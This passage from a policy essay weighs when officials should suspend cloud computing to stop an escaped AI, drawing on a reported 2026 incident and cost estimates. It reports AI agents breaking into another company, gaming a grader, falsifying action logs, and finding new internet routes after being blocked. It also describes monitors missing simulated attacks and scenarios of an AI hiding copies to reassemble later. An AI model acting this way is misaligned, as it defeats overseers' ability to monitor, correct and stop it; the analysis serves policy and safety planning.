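What happened in the weeks before the break-in is harder to blame on the AI's speed. The attack on Hugging Face came sixty days after the first message and two weeks after the June alert. In June, staff had time to stop the run but advised that they did not need to. In early July they paused some tests, but resumed them on July 7 after rebuilding the service. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board. These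 events are better evidence for acting on weak signs than for the claim that AI moves too fast for people to decide what to do.

OpenAI also said that the monitoring it has since installed, which uses AI to read the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but it is the company's own judgment about a case it had already studied. The report gives no figure for how often the same monitor would raise false alarms. An earlier alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and the June alert came 14 days ahead and changed nothing. This is presumably one reason OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes.

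None of this would have justified a mass suspension. The agents attacked other companies' computers, but the models ran on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI's timeline lists no case of a model copying itself elsewhere. Stopping one set of tests would have been enough at any point before July 11. Officials who apply the lesson of this incident to shared infrastructure are assuming that the next agents will be harder to locate.

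### How fast software can spread

The Slammer worm of January 2003 was a simple program that copied itself between computers running a flawed Microsoft database product. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached over 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Its traffic overloaded networks, with effects that included cancelled flights and failed cash machines, even though it carried no instructions to do damage.

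Slammer shows that software can spread before anyone has time to make a phone call, but not that an AI would spread as fast. The worm fit into one network packet of 404 bytes, whereas the files of a large AI model might fill a terabyte, about 2.5 billion times as much. Sending a terabyte takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and more than two hours over a connection of one gigabit. Slammer also needed only an ordinary machine that its owner had not updated, whereas each copy of a large model needs a server with enough suitable chips, which someone must pay for or the AI must use without being noticed.

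An AI could spread its activity faster by placing small programs on many computers and directing them from its original servers, but shutting down those servers would then disable it. An AI becomes hard to stop when it has independent copies, which are slower to create. One copy would become about 1,000 after ten doublings, which would take ten hours if the number doubled every hour and ten days if it doubled every day.

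A human order to suspend early, on incomplete evidence, is most useful when an AI spreads over hours or a few days. The later stages of the Hugging Face incident moved at about that pace, although the agents were gaining access rather than copying themselves. Against something as fast as Slammer, an official who acted on weak evidence would still be too late, and only an automatic halt could help. If copies take weeks to establish themselves, investigators have time to look more closely first.

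### Why silence is weak reassurance

If an AI can hide its activity, officials learn little from a day without alerts, which gives them another reason not to wait. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time.

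Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that an AI has escaped, and a monitor that catches half of real escapes reports nothing. The probability of an escape then falls only to about 5%. Checking again may not lower it much further, because the same kinds of attack can evade the monitor each time, as 20 of Anthropic's 40 test attacks did. Anthropic designed those attacks to be hard to catch, so ordinary misbehavior might be easier to detect.

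Agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to falsify records. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, which showed a different command from the one the machine had run. All the false entries they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones, partly because they had to rely on an OpenAI model to read most of the material. Their findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the manipulation it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see.

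The agents were trying to fool an automatic scoring program, not people. They left tens of thousands of messages on the main board between July 8 and July 13, many of them about cheating, yet OpenAI did not disable the message boards until July 20. An AI that deliberately avoided human investigators would presumably be harder to catch.

Officials can take this reasoning too far. If suspicious activity is evidence of an escaped AI, the absence of such activity is at least slight evidence against one. Officials who treated a lack of suspicious activity as a sign of an AI clever enough to hide could never conclude that an alarm was false, and would have no grounds for ending a suspension.

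### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Critics object that this argument would justify almost any shutdown, because even a tiny probability of a large enough loss outweighs the harm done by suspending. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger raises the reward until it outweighs Pascal's doubts, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

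The problem arises even if officials put a finite value on human survival. Suppose they value each of about 8 billion lives at $10 million, which is close to the figure that US agencies use. The loss from extinction is then $80,000 trillion. If a suspension costs $50 billion and would work perfectly, it is justified under the cost-loss rule whenever the probability of extinction exceeds about 1 in 1.6 million. No society could follow this rule, because an authority acting at that threshold would order about 1.6 million suspensions for each real threat, at a cost of roughly 700 years of the world's economic output.

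MIRI's researchers would reply that they don't rely on tiny probabilities, because they think building superintelligent AI would probably cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky made a similar point about other subjects in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), which criticizes people who dismiss any argument with a huge payoff even when the odds are not small. This reply is a good defense of halting AI development if the researchers' estimate is right, but it is a weaker defense of emergency suspensions. Officials deciding whether to close cloud regions tonight need to know the chance that a particular alarm is genuine. That chance could be below 1%, as in the earlier example of a detector at cloud providers, even if AI is likely to cause a catastrophe eventually.

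A better answer is to require evidence about the particular incident. The mugger's promise is worthless as evidence because anyone could make it, true or not, whereas investigators are much more likely to find an agent running on servers without authorization if there is a real threat than if there is none. Supporters of early suspension can insist on evidence of that kind and still accept far less than proof. They then have to say how much evidence is enough, and they cannot work that out from the size of the catastrophe.

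### Precaution has victims too

Early suspension applies the precautionary principle, which has several versions. A mild one appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on those who want to carry on an activity. Under that version, cloud providers might have to show that no rogue AI was on their machines before they could keep running them.

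The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version of the principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. A regulator that delays a new medicine protects some patients from side effects and lets others die for lack of treatment. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook the rest. Officials who had to avoid any action that might cause serious harm could neither suspend computing during an alarm nor let it continue.

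Supporters can answer that they are comparing the two harms. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* supports special precautions against catastrophes. It also accepts that people who cannot estimate probabilities may sometimes be right to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, provided they do not give up too much. A mass suspension might fail that condition because the harm it causes would be large and certain. It is attractive only if the authority can keep suspensions short or rare.

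More precise shutdowns would weaken the objection. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the most advanced AI chips are specialized, so governments could monitor or restrict them with little effect on ordinary computers. If a suspension stopped only those chips, a hospital's patient records might stay online while an escaped AI lost the hardware it ran best on. Some hospitals and businesses would still lose AI services that run on the same chips, and a model that could run on cheaper hardware might survive.

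Defenders also need computing to investigate an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to detect the break-in and to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, so it ran an openly available model on its own infrastructure. If a mass suspension had taken that infrastructure offline, the investigators would have lost the tool they were using to work out what had happened, and the authority would have waited longer to learn whether its alarm was false.

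### Systems that have already spread

A suspension may also come too late if the AI has already spread to personal computers. Barnett and colleagues list methods to research for that case, including shutting down parts of the electrical grid and disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic weapons. Either could do more damage than closing data centers.

Even a system that seems to have stopped might return. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its files among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news. When the program detects that governments are lifting restrictions, it reassembles the AI. The Slammer worm posed a simpler version of this problem. It existed only in a computer's memory, so restarting the computer removed it, but the computer could catch it again within minutes if the owner reconnected without fixing the flaw it exploited.

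Supporters reply that this is a reason to suspend sooner, before the AI has made copies. They can also argue that even a partial suspension could help. Gruetzemacher would accept an AI surviving for a time if it were contained and could no longer operate freely. He also thinks that partly disrupting networks could be useful, even though the AI would probably continue to spread. Slowing it down could give investigators time to find the remaining copies.

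That reply works only if officials know roughly how far the AI has spread. Closing many data centers at once helps only if the AI has left its first site but has not yet reached hardware that no closure would affect, and officials who acted early would not know whether both conditions held.

Acting early also makes it harder to know when to stop. Gruetzemacher would keep each measure against a hostile AI in place until people verified that the threat was gone. An authority that closed data centers because it could not find the AI would have to find it, or become confident that it was never there, before reopening them. The less evidence the authority had at the start, the longer that might take, so a suspension that officials expected to last a weekend could last weeks.

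## The case for holding back: what a false alarm would cost

People who favor holding back see a mass compute suspension as a disaster in itself. They can accept that AI may be dangerous and still think an authority needs strong grounds before it cuts off computers that others depend on.

So far, critics have aimed most of these arguments at kill switches rather than mass suspensions. In *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen object to the AI Kill Switch Act because they expect a mandatory switch to create new dangers for infrastructure that the US economy needs, without solving the problem that worries its supporters. They prefer rigorous testing, secure design and resilience. According to a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the bill would also let the government order a shutdown after a serious incident.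 Such an order would stop AI models but leave the rest of the cloud running. The worry about critical infrastructure is therefore more serious for a mass suspension, which would stop ordinary computing too.

Public opinion may push officials toward a suspension. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll, taken after the incidents of summer 2026, in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted AI development paused. Officials who hesitated during an alarm would have to answer to those voters, and holding back would be harder if nobody had decided beforehand what justified a suspension.

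Even people who would accept drastic measures worry about false alarms. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 measures, such as shutting down electricity, because a false positive could be catastrophic. The exception is when people can no longer order those measures themselves. Gruetzemacher also proposes that an incident warrants a given class of measures only if its damage is roughly as large as the damage those measures would do.

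That rule would exclude some triggers that sound severe. According to FindLaw, the AI Kill Switch Act would let officials slow or stop a model that had caused ten or more deaths or over $100 million in damage. That threshold may be proportionate for one model, but closing cloud regions would cost far more than $100 million. The rule is less helpful when a threat is still growing. An authority that waited until an escaped AI had done $50 billion of damage might be unable to stop it. The authority therefore has to compare the cost of a suspension with the harm still to come.

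### What computing failures have cost

Nobody has measured the cost of a mass suspension, but analysts have estimated losses from large accidental failures. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Parametrix, a firm that models and insures against cloud outages, estimated in *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) that the failure cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion in direct losses. Health care companies lost $1.94 billion of that and banks $1.15 billion.

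These figures come from a model rather than the companies' accounts, and they exclude smaller businesses and foreign firms. They also reflect an unusually awkward repair, because technicians had to fix many of the computers by hand. An orderly suspension would leave computers in working order for their owners to restart, but it would stop many more of them.

The failure at Amazon Web Services on October 20, 2025 is closer to the closure of a cloud region. A software fault disrupted the company's northern Virginia region for about 15 hours. Parametrix put the direct losses of US companies at $500 million to $650 million. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million. Insured losses are usually smaller than total losses because many firms have no cover and many policies pay nothing for the first several hours. The outage was also much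 milder than a full closure would be, because some services in the region kept working and others returned within hours.

Insurers have also modeled longer outages. *Cloud Down* (2018), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the modeling firm AIR Worldwide, gives central estimates of $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion for the losses if one of the three largest cloud providers went offline in the United States for three to six days. *Counting the Cost* (2017), by Lloyd's and the analytics firm Cyence, examined an attack on software that many cloud providers shared. It estimated an average loss of $4.6 billion for a large event and $53 billion for an extreme one, with a range of about $15 billion to $121 billion for the extreme event.

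Both Lloyd's reports concern business losses that insurers might have to cover, so they include little about patients or people who cannot buy food. They are also old, and businesses now use the cloud much more. Gartner, a market research firm, put worldwide spending on public cloud services at about $180 billion in 2018 and forecast about $720 billion for 2025, four times as much. Businesses may now have fewer ways of working without the cloud.

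Studies of deliberate internet shutdowns give lower figures. Deloitte's *The Economic Impact of Disruptions to Internet Connectivity* (2016) estimated that a highly connected country would lose $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people, or about 1.9% of its daily output. In the United States today, where annual output is roughly $31 trillion, 1.9% would be $1.6 billion a day. Darrell West's *Internet Shutdowns Cost Countries $2.4 Billion Last Year* (Brookings Institution, 2016) put the combined cost of 81 shutdowns in 19 countries at $2.4 billion.

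The estimates from those shutdowns are hard to apply to a mass suspension. Governments often block mobile data or a few social media services while banks keep their private connections. The estimates are also based on how much of an economy is online, not on observations of how businesses cope when they lose their own records and software. Deloitte's figure is probably too low for a country whose shops and hospitals can no longer reach their servers.

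### Harm to patients

These failures can kill people as well as lose money, because some of the computers belong to hospitals. The best evidence comes from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organization's systems and demand payment. *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay, estimates that such attacks on US hospitals killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. About three in 100 Medicare patients in hospital die there in normal times, compared with about four in 100 of those already in a hospital when an attack on it began.

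An attack on one hospital also harms patients at nearby hospitals whose computers still work. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (2023), by Dameff, Tully and colleagues, examined two emergency departments in San Diego while a neighboring hospital group was under attack for about a month in 2021. Ambulance arrivals rose by 35% from the weeks before, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47 as patients came from elsewhere. In a mass suspension, the neighboring hospitals might be offline too, leaving nowhere to send those patients.

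Suppose 200,000 Medicare patients are in US hospitals when a suspension begins, and one hospital in ten is disrupted as badly as it would be by ransomware. One extra death per 100 patients at those hospitals would mean about 200 deaths, or about 1,000 if half of all hospitals were disrupted that badly. This rough estimate fits a suspension of a week or more better than one of a day, because hospitals often need weeks to recover from ransomware. It also leaves out younger patients.

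It is uncertain how many hospitals a suspension would affect. In a study of the CrowdStrike failure, Tully and colleagues (2025) scanned hospital networks from the internet and found disrupted services at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. About a fifth of those services were directly involved in patient care. The scans could detect that a service had gone offline, but not whether patients were harmed. Some hospitals keep their main records on their own servers and would lose only secondary systems if cloud services stopped, while others rent the system that holds all their prescriptions and would lose access to it.

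### A global internet shutdown

The largest version of the measure would cut off the internet everywhere. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers this as a response to an AI that has already spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer concludes that a shutdown without preparation would do massive economic harm and significant harm to human well-being. Finance, traffic control, public safety, military operations and the control systems of essential industries depend on the internet. Vermeer does not estimate the cost in money, which would depend on which of these functions failed and for how long.

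Vermeer deliberately leaves out more local measures, including cutting power to data centers, so the conclusion does not apply directly to closing cloud regions. But closing them could also disrupt the internet. Vermeer cites a 2016 estimate that 50% to 70% of all internet traffic passed through data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia. These buildings house exchange points, where separate networks pass traffic to one another. Closing every data center in the county without exempting the exchange points would disrupt the internet even for people who had never rented a cloud server.

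A shutdown might also weaken the response to the threat. Vermeer points out that people would have to remove the AI from infected systems while coordinating without the internet. Vermeer also assesses nuclear explosions in space, which would damage electronics over a wide area, and adds the condition that they must hurt the AI more than they hurt humanity's ability to fight back. The same condition makes sense for a suspension, since investigators like those at Hugging Face need computers to hunt the AI.

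### Why a week costs more or less than seven days

Multiplying the cost of a one-day outage by seven could badly misjudge the cost of a week-long mass suspension, giving a figure that is either too high or too low. West's calculation for internet shutdowns uses roughly this method, applying a daily loss to the length of each shutdown.

Much of the cost of a suspension doesn't depend on how long it lasts. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because it struggled to match crews with planes, and it put its loss at about $500 million. AWS fixed the original fault in its 2025 outage in under three hours, but the systems that start and manage its servers then developed a backlog, and some services did not return to normal for another 12 hours. A one-hour suspension could therefore cost nearly as much as a one-day suspension,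 and dividing the daily cost by 24 would miss most of it.

Other losses appear only after reserves run out. Vermeer gives the example of the domain name system, which converts website names into numerical addresses. If its central servers stopped, stored copies would keep most lookups working at first, but after a day most would probably fail. Businesses also have reserves, such as the stock on a pharmacy's shelves or a warehouse's printed orders. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause tremendous supply chain shocks or even complete failure, and finds no comparable historical event.

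Failures can also combine. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee every way that failures will interact. A bakery might survive losing its ordering software or its bank's payment system, but not both in a week when its flour supplier can't schedule deliveries. Estimates that add up each company's losses separately will leave out the damage caused by such combinations.

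Some effects reduce the cost of each extra day. A customer who could not buy a refrigerator on Monday may buy it the following week, and a factory may work overtime to catch up. Staff learn to keep records on paper. In an ordinary outage, companies can also move work to another region or provider, which is one reason past losses were modest. A mass suspension might shut those down too, including the backup regions that companies had paid for.

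### A range for one day and for seven

Any estimate of the total cost has to separate the chips that run AI from the rest of the cloud. In an AI-only suspension, operators would turn off specialized AI chips and leave ordinary servers running, whereas a general cloud suspension would stop both.

The table gives a range for each kind of suspension in the United States. The general figures assume that the three largest cloud providers close. These are rough calculations from the evidence above, with several assumptions that nobody has tested.

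| | One day | Seven days |
|---|---|---|
| **AI chips only** | $1–4 billion | $7–30 billion |
| **General cloud** | $5–25 billion | $60–300 billion |

The low figures for AI chips are based on *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. It estimated that the time workers saved with generative AI in late 2024 had raised US productivity by about 1.1%. The country produces about $85 billion a day, so losing that help for a day would cost about $1 billion. The high figures assume a loss of 5%, to allow for much heavier use of AI since then. Both seven-day figures are seven times the daily loss. That is reasonable if the main loss is AI's help with each day's work, but too low if essential services have handed tasks to AI that their staff can no longer do.

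The low figure for one day without the general cloud is the CrowdStrike estimate, rounded down. The low figure for seven days is four times $14.7 billion, the upper Lloyd's estimate for a six-day outage at one provider. The multiplier reflects the growth in cloud spending. The result is cautious because the suspension would close three providers for a day longer.

The high figures are based on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that a general suspension stops 30% of US output on the first day and an average of 50% over a week, as reserves run out and failures combine. US output was only about 9% lower in the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, than in the quarter before. But many people kept working then because the cloud was available, so that drop is not a reliable upper limit.

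None of the figures includes deaths, losses abroad or the harm done if people comply less with later orders. At the earlier example's value of $10 million a life, 200 deaths would add $2 billion and 1,000 would add $10 billion. Those amounts would raise the estimate for a short suspension considerably but make little difference to the estimate for a long one.

In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, the case for holding back is strongest against a seven-day general suspension. Suspending promptly on a single alarm would avert an expected loss of about $85 billion, well above the cost of any one-day suspension in the table. A seven-day halt to AI chips would also be worthwhile, even if it were only half as effective. A seven-day general suspension would be worthwhile if its cost were near the low end of its range, but near the high end it would cost more than three times the expected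 loss it averted.

An authority would have to make that comparison before it knew how long the suspension would last. If officials ordered a one-day suspension and then could not confirm that the AI was gone, they would have to accept the seven-day cost or restore computing without knowing whether it was. People who favor holding back can reasonably insist that officials consider from the start how long the suspension is likely to last, instead of approving it a day at a time because a single day costs little.

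Repeated false alarms make the objection stronger. In the example, acting on every alarm meant about 106 suspensions for each real threat. If each suspension shut down the general cloud for a week, the total cost would be between $6.4 trillion and $32 trillion. If each halted AI chips for a day, the total would be $106 billion to $424 billion. Even supporters of early action would presumably want better evidence before shutting down the general cloud for a week than before halting AI chips for a day.

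### What happened to officials in 1976

Officials also have to consider how a false alarm would affect their own careers. A well-documented example is the US swine flu vaccination program, which Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reconstructed in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978).

In early 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died from a flu virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and tests indicated that it had infected several hundred others. David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country before winter. In his memo, he called widespread swine flu a strong possibility but gave no probability. He also argued, much as supporters of early suspension do now, that the government could tolerate wasted spending better than needless deaths. President Gerald Ford announced the vaccination program on March 24.

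Vaccinations began in October, although no further outbreak had appeared. The government halted the program in December, after reports that some of the more than 40 million people vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The pandemic never came. Within weeks of taking office in early 1977, health secretary Joseph Califano removed Sencer from the post. Califano then commissioned Neustadt and Fineberg's study.

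One of Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticisms was that officials decided more than they had to in March. The two did not conclude that the government should have ignored the virus, but thought it could have ordered the vaccine and decided later whether to inject people. Nobody specified what evidence, or lack of evidence, would lead officials to reconsider. The summer passed without an outbreak, and the program continued because nobody had set a point at which to stop it.

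Officials in 1976 had about six months between deciding to vaccinate against swine flu and giving the first injections. People responding to an escaped AI might have six hours, so they could not spend months preparing before they decided. But they could do much of the preparation before any alarm, and they could set a suspension to end at a fixed time unless somebody justified extending it.

The case also shows why officials might hold back too much. Sencer's choice could have been reasonable given what people knew in March and still have looked foolish by December. Officials who expect to be judged only by whether the threat turned out to be real may refuse to suspend computing even when the expected benefit is much greater than the harm. The risk of losing their jobs influences their decision, but it doesn't belong in the calculation of whether a suspension is worthwhile, because the loss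 of an official's job doesn't harm the public in the way the loss of a hospital's records does.

### Using the power against rivals

A government that could close cloud regions during an emergency might use that power for other purposes, as many governments already do with internet shutdowns. The digital rights group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Conflicts and protests were the most common triggers. Officials often cite public safety when they order a shutdown, and people outside the government may have no way to check whether that is the real reason.

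In 2026 the Pentagon used national security powers against an American AI company, designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it sought assurances that its AI, Claude, would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In Lawfare, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein called the government's move legally dubious. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law.

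The dispute shows that a judge can find political retaliation in an action that the government justified on security grounds. Rozenshtein made a broader complaint about the separate export-control order of June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he argued that the government has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

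A mass suspension would be a poor way to target a single critic because it would also hurt the government's supporters. Officials are more likely to abuse their control over how the suspension is carried out. They might close a rival company's data centers first, keep them closed longest, or exempt friendly businesses. An opposition party could lose its website and donor records a week before an election, even if the order did not name any target. Published rules for exemptions and reopening would make such favoritism easier to spot, though they would not prevent an official from inventing the emergency.

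CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that mandatory kill switches would discourage other governments from using American AI and reinforce European fears that Washington could turn off American technology at will. The power could therefore do harm even if nobody ever used it, because customers could move to providers that they trust more but that may be less secure. The piece also objects that the bill gives the federal cybersecurity agency too much discretion over what counts as a risk.

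### Provoking a shutdown on purpose

A hostile state, a criminal group or a speculator betting against cloud companies might forge evidence of a rogue AI to provoke a suspension. If a fake alarm cost $1 million to stage and caused a one-day general suspension, its victims would lose at least $5 billion. A foreign military could also time the alarm to coincide with an attack, when hospitals and emergency services would most need their computers.

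Hoaxes have closed large public systems before. On December 15, 2015, Los Angeles closed more than 900 schools, with about 640,000 students, after officials received an emailed threat of violence. New York received a very similar email, judged it a hoax and kept its schools open. The sender needed no weapons to disrupt Los Angeles. Officials there had to decide within hours, and they chose the action that would protect children if the threat was real. If the threat had been real, New York's officials would have made the worse decision.

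An attacker could create a false sign of a rogue AI by running a real AI agent on stolen cloud accounts and instructing it to resist removal. This might be harder than sending an email, because investigators could look for the program and examine what it had done. But they would find real suspicious activity, and might need days to learn that a person was directing it. Stopping that agent would still be sensible, but shutting down several cloud regions to find copies that did not exist would give the attacker what they wanted.

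An attacker might gain control of an AI kill switch. CyberScoop compares proposed kill switches with the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way to read them. In 1994, researchers found a serious flaw in the chip that outsiders could exploit. CyberScoop acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the chip put private messages at risk while a kill switch could put systems offline. It also warns that AI agents are entering banking, power grids and water systems, so an attacker who controlled the switch could disrupt those services as well as chatbots.

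The danger of sabotage depends on how a suspension would work. A single remote command that could shut down every region would be a very attractive target. Requiring each operator to confirm the order and shut down its own data centers would force an attacker to deceive or compromise many organizations, but it would also slow a real suspension. Some of the delay that supporters of early action dislike would therefore protect against sabotage.

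### Making a suspension less harmful

Supporters of early action have a good reply to much of this. A country that prepared for a suspension could suffer much less from it. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders who know the harm will be manageable are more likely to authorize a shutdown when one is necessary. Food supplies, medicines and backup power are the priorities, and Gruetzemacher thinks work on them faces less political opposition than slowing AI development.

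The cost-loss rule supports this argument. Suppose a seven-day general suspension would cost $150 billion without preparation. That is more than the $85 billion benefit of acting on the single alarm in the example, so the authority should hold back. If preparation halved the cost to $75 billion, acting would be worthwhile on the same evidence. Preparation would also reduce the harm if the alarm proved false.

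One way to prepare is to keep essential services out of the suspension. Hospitals could keep recent copies of prescriptions and allergies on computers inside the building, and practice working from them. Cloud providers could put emergency services on separate servers that would stay on, if an AI could not easily move there. Sweden's central bank set July 2026 as the target date for letting people buy essentials such as food and medicine by card during a communications failure of up to seven days. The plan had nothing to do with AI, but it would help during a suspension of the same length.

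Restarting also needs planning. Gruetzemacher suggests that data centers return first to a restricted "safe mode" in which staff can run checks before restoring full service. The AWS backlog in 2025 is another reason to restart in stages, since thousands of customers reconnecting at once could overload the systems that manage the servers. Publishing the order in which services will return would let a clinic plan for six hours offline or for three days.

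Planning can make a suspension smaller. Vermeer expects that if governments and companies coordinate before a crisis, they could respond locally, regionally or nationally, rather than relying on one country to impose a global shutdown with a low chance of success. Jackson argues that damaging AI accidents may become common, so countries that recover from them well could gain more economically from AI over time than countries that developed it first. Jackson is writing about harm from AI, but the same resilience would help during a suspension, for example in a hospital that can work without its servers for two days.

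Gruetzemacher adds that preparation might deter an AI from trying to escape, since a threat to shut everything down is more credible if people can survive the shutdown. This benefit is more speculative than the others, which don't depend on how an AI thinks. It assumes that the AI would understand the preparations, compare its chances and change its plans.

People who favor holding back might still worry that making suspensions less costly would tempt officials to order more of them. Under the cost-loss rule, halving the cost of a suspension also halves the probability at which it becomes worthwhile. Each false alarm would do less damage, but there could be more of them, and an unprepared small business might suffer as much as before in each one. Preparation also has to go beyond written plans. Gruetzemacher notes that the Department of Homeland Security is responsible for making American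 society resilient, but that the public cannot tell how well its plans would cope with a nationwide loss of critical infrastructure. Until somebody tests those plans, officials would be unwise to assume the lower cost when deciding whether to suspend.

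## The case for graduated and reversible suspension

People who favor a graduated approach think that officials have to choose between suspending everything and doing nothing only if nobody has prepared intermediate measures. For example, a cloud provider that has already built a way to slow down suspicious accounts can use it within minutes of an alarm, instead of having to either shut everything off or wait.

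If incidents jump from one data center to a great many, as Gruetzemacher expects, closing data centers a few at a time will not help much. But officials can also vary what the computers are allowed to do, so they could limit every data center in a country without shutting any down.

### From throttling to restart

The scheme in this table is illustrative. Gruetzemacher proposes many of these measures and wants more senior people to approve each stage, but the choice of officials is an assumption.

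| Step | What operators do | Who might approve it | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Cap how fast accounts can rent new servers or send out data | The provider's duty manager | Speed, mainly for heavy users |
| Restrict functions | Block new accounts, and stop AI agents from running code or opening internet connections | The provider's chief executive | AI agents and new services |
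| Isolate suspect sites | Disconnect particular data centers but leave the machines on | A national regulator | All service from those sites |
| Suspend | Shut down whole regions, starting with AI chips | The head of government | Most or all cloud services |
| Restart in safe mode | Restore limited functions while staff run checks | The head of government, on investigators' advice | Some functions, for days or weeks |

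Throttling network connections slows the copying of an AI model. A one-terabyte model that takes minutes to send over a fast connection would take about 22 hours under a cap of 100 megabits per second. A clinic's appointment system sends little data and might work normally under that cap, but a video service would be disrupted.

Isolation stops an AI at one site from reaching other sites. Because the machines stay on, investigators can still examine their working memory. The AI may keep running inside the isolated site, so the disconnection has to be complete.

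Officials would not have to begin with the mildest step. If investigators had already found copies in three regions, an authority could isolate those regions at once. Approval becomes harder to get at each step because mistakes would do more harm. Senior approval also takes time, so the scheme would need deputies who could act at any hour.

The earlier invented example shows what a partial step could be worth. Suppose the second signal takes 36 hours to arrive, and the AI has a 2% chance each hour of moving beyond the reach of any suspension. Suspending after 36 hours would avert only 43% of the loss, so the authority should suspend at the first alarm, for a net benefit of $34.7 billion. Now suppose that throttling costs $2 billion and halves the hourly chance to 1%. Suspending after 36 hours would then avert 63% of the loss. Throttling immediately, and suspending only if the second signal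 appears, is then worth about $42.8 billion.

Mistakes also become much cheaper. For each real threat that set off the first alarm, officials would throttle about 106 times and suspend about five times, at a total cost of roughly $460 billion. Suspending at every alarm would cost $5.3 trillion. Throttling also gives investigators more time, since the authority could wait about 55 hours for the second signal instead of 30.

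These benefits depend on the throttle slowing the AI. If the throttle had no effect, the same plan would be worth only $28.4 billion, and the authority would have done better to suspend at once.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher argues that accidents and adversaries need different kinds of halt. In an accident, AI systems get out of hand without any of them working against human control. For example, thousands of companies' purchasing agents might bid against one another for electricity faster than anyone could intervene. Disconnecting the agents would end the problem, because it consists of their reactions to one another.

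A circuit breaker suits this kind of failure because it acts automatically and staff can reset the system after a check. Nuclear reactors and electrical grids have similar protection. Gruetzemacher thinks governments and companies could install circuit breakers for AI now with fairly little political difficulty.

If officials disconnect a hostile AI for an hour and then reconnect it, the AI can carry on from where it stopped, and it may have learned how they respond. Gruetzemacher would therefore keep each measure in place until people have verified that the threat is gone, rather than lift it after a set time. The idea of a ladder of measures comes from nuclear strategy, where each step was partly a signal to the other side. Gruetzemacher uses it mainly to keep the response in proportion and to require a decision before each increase.

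Officials may not know whether they face an adversary or an accident. Gruetzemacher describes systems whose combined behavior looks hostile but results only from their complexity. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were also hard to classify, because they were trying to pass a test rather than take over anything, yet they found new routes to the internet after staff had closed an old one. A quick reset would give an adversary another chance, while treating an accident as an adversary could needlessly keep hospitals offline for days. One compromise is to allow a single quick reset and treat any recurrence as adversarial. Under that rule, the agents' return to the internet on July 8 would have led to a longer halt.

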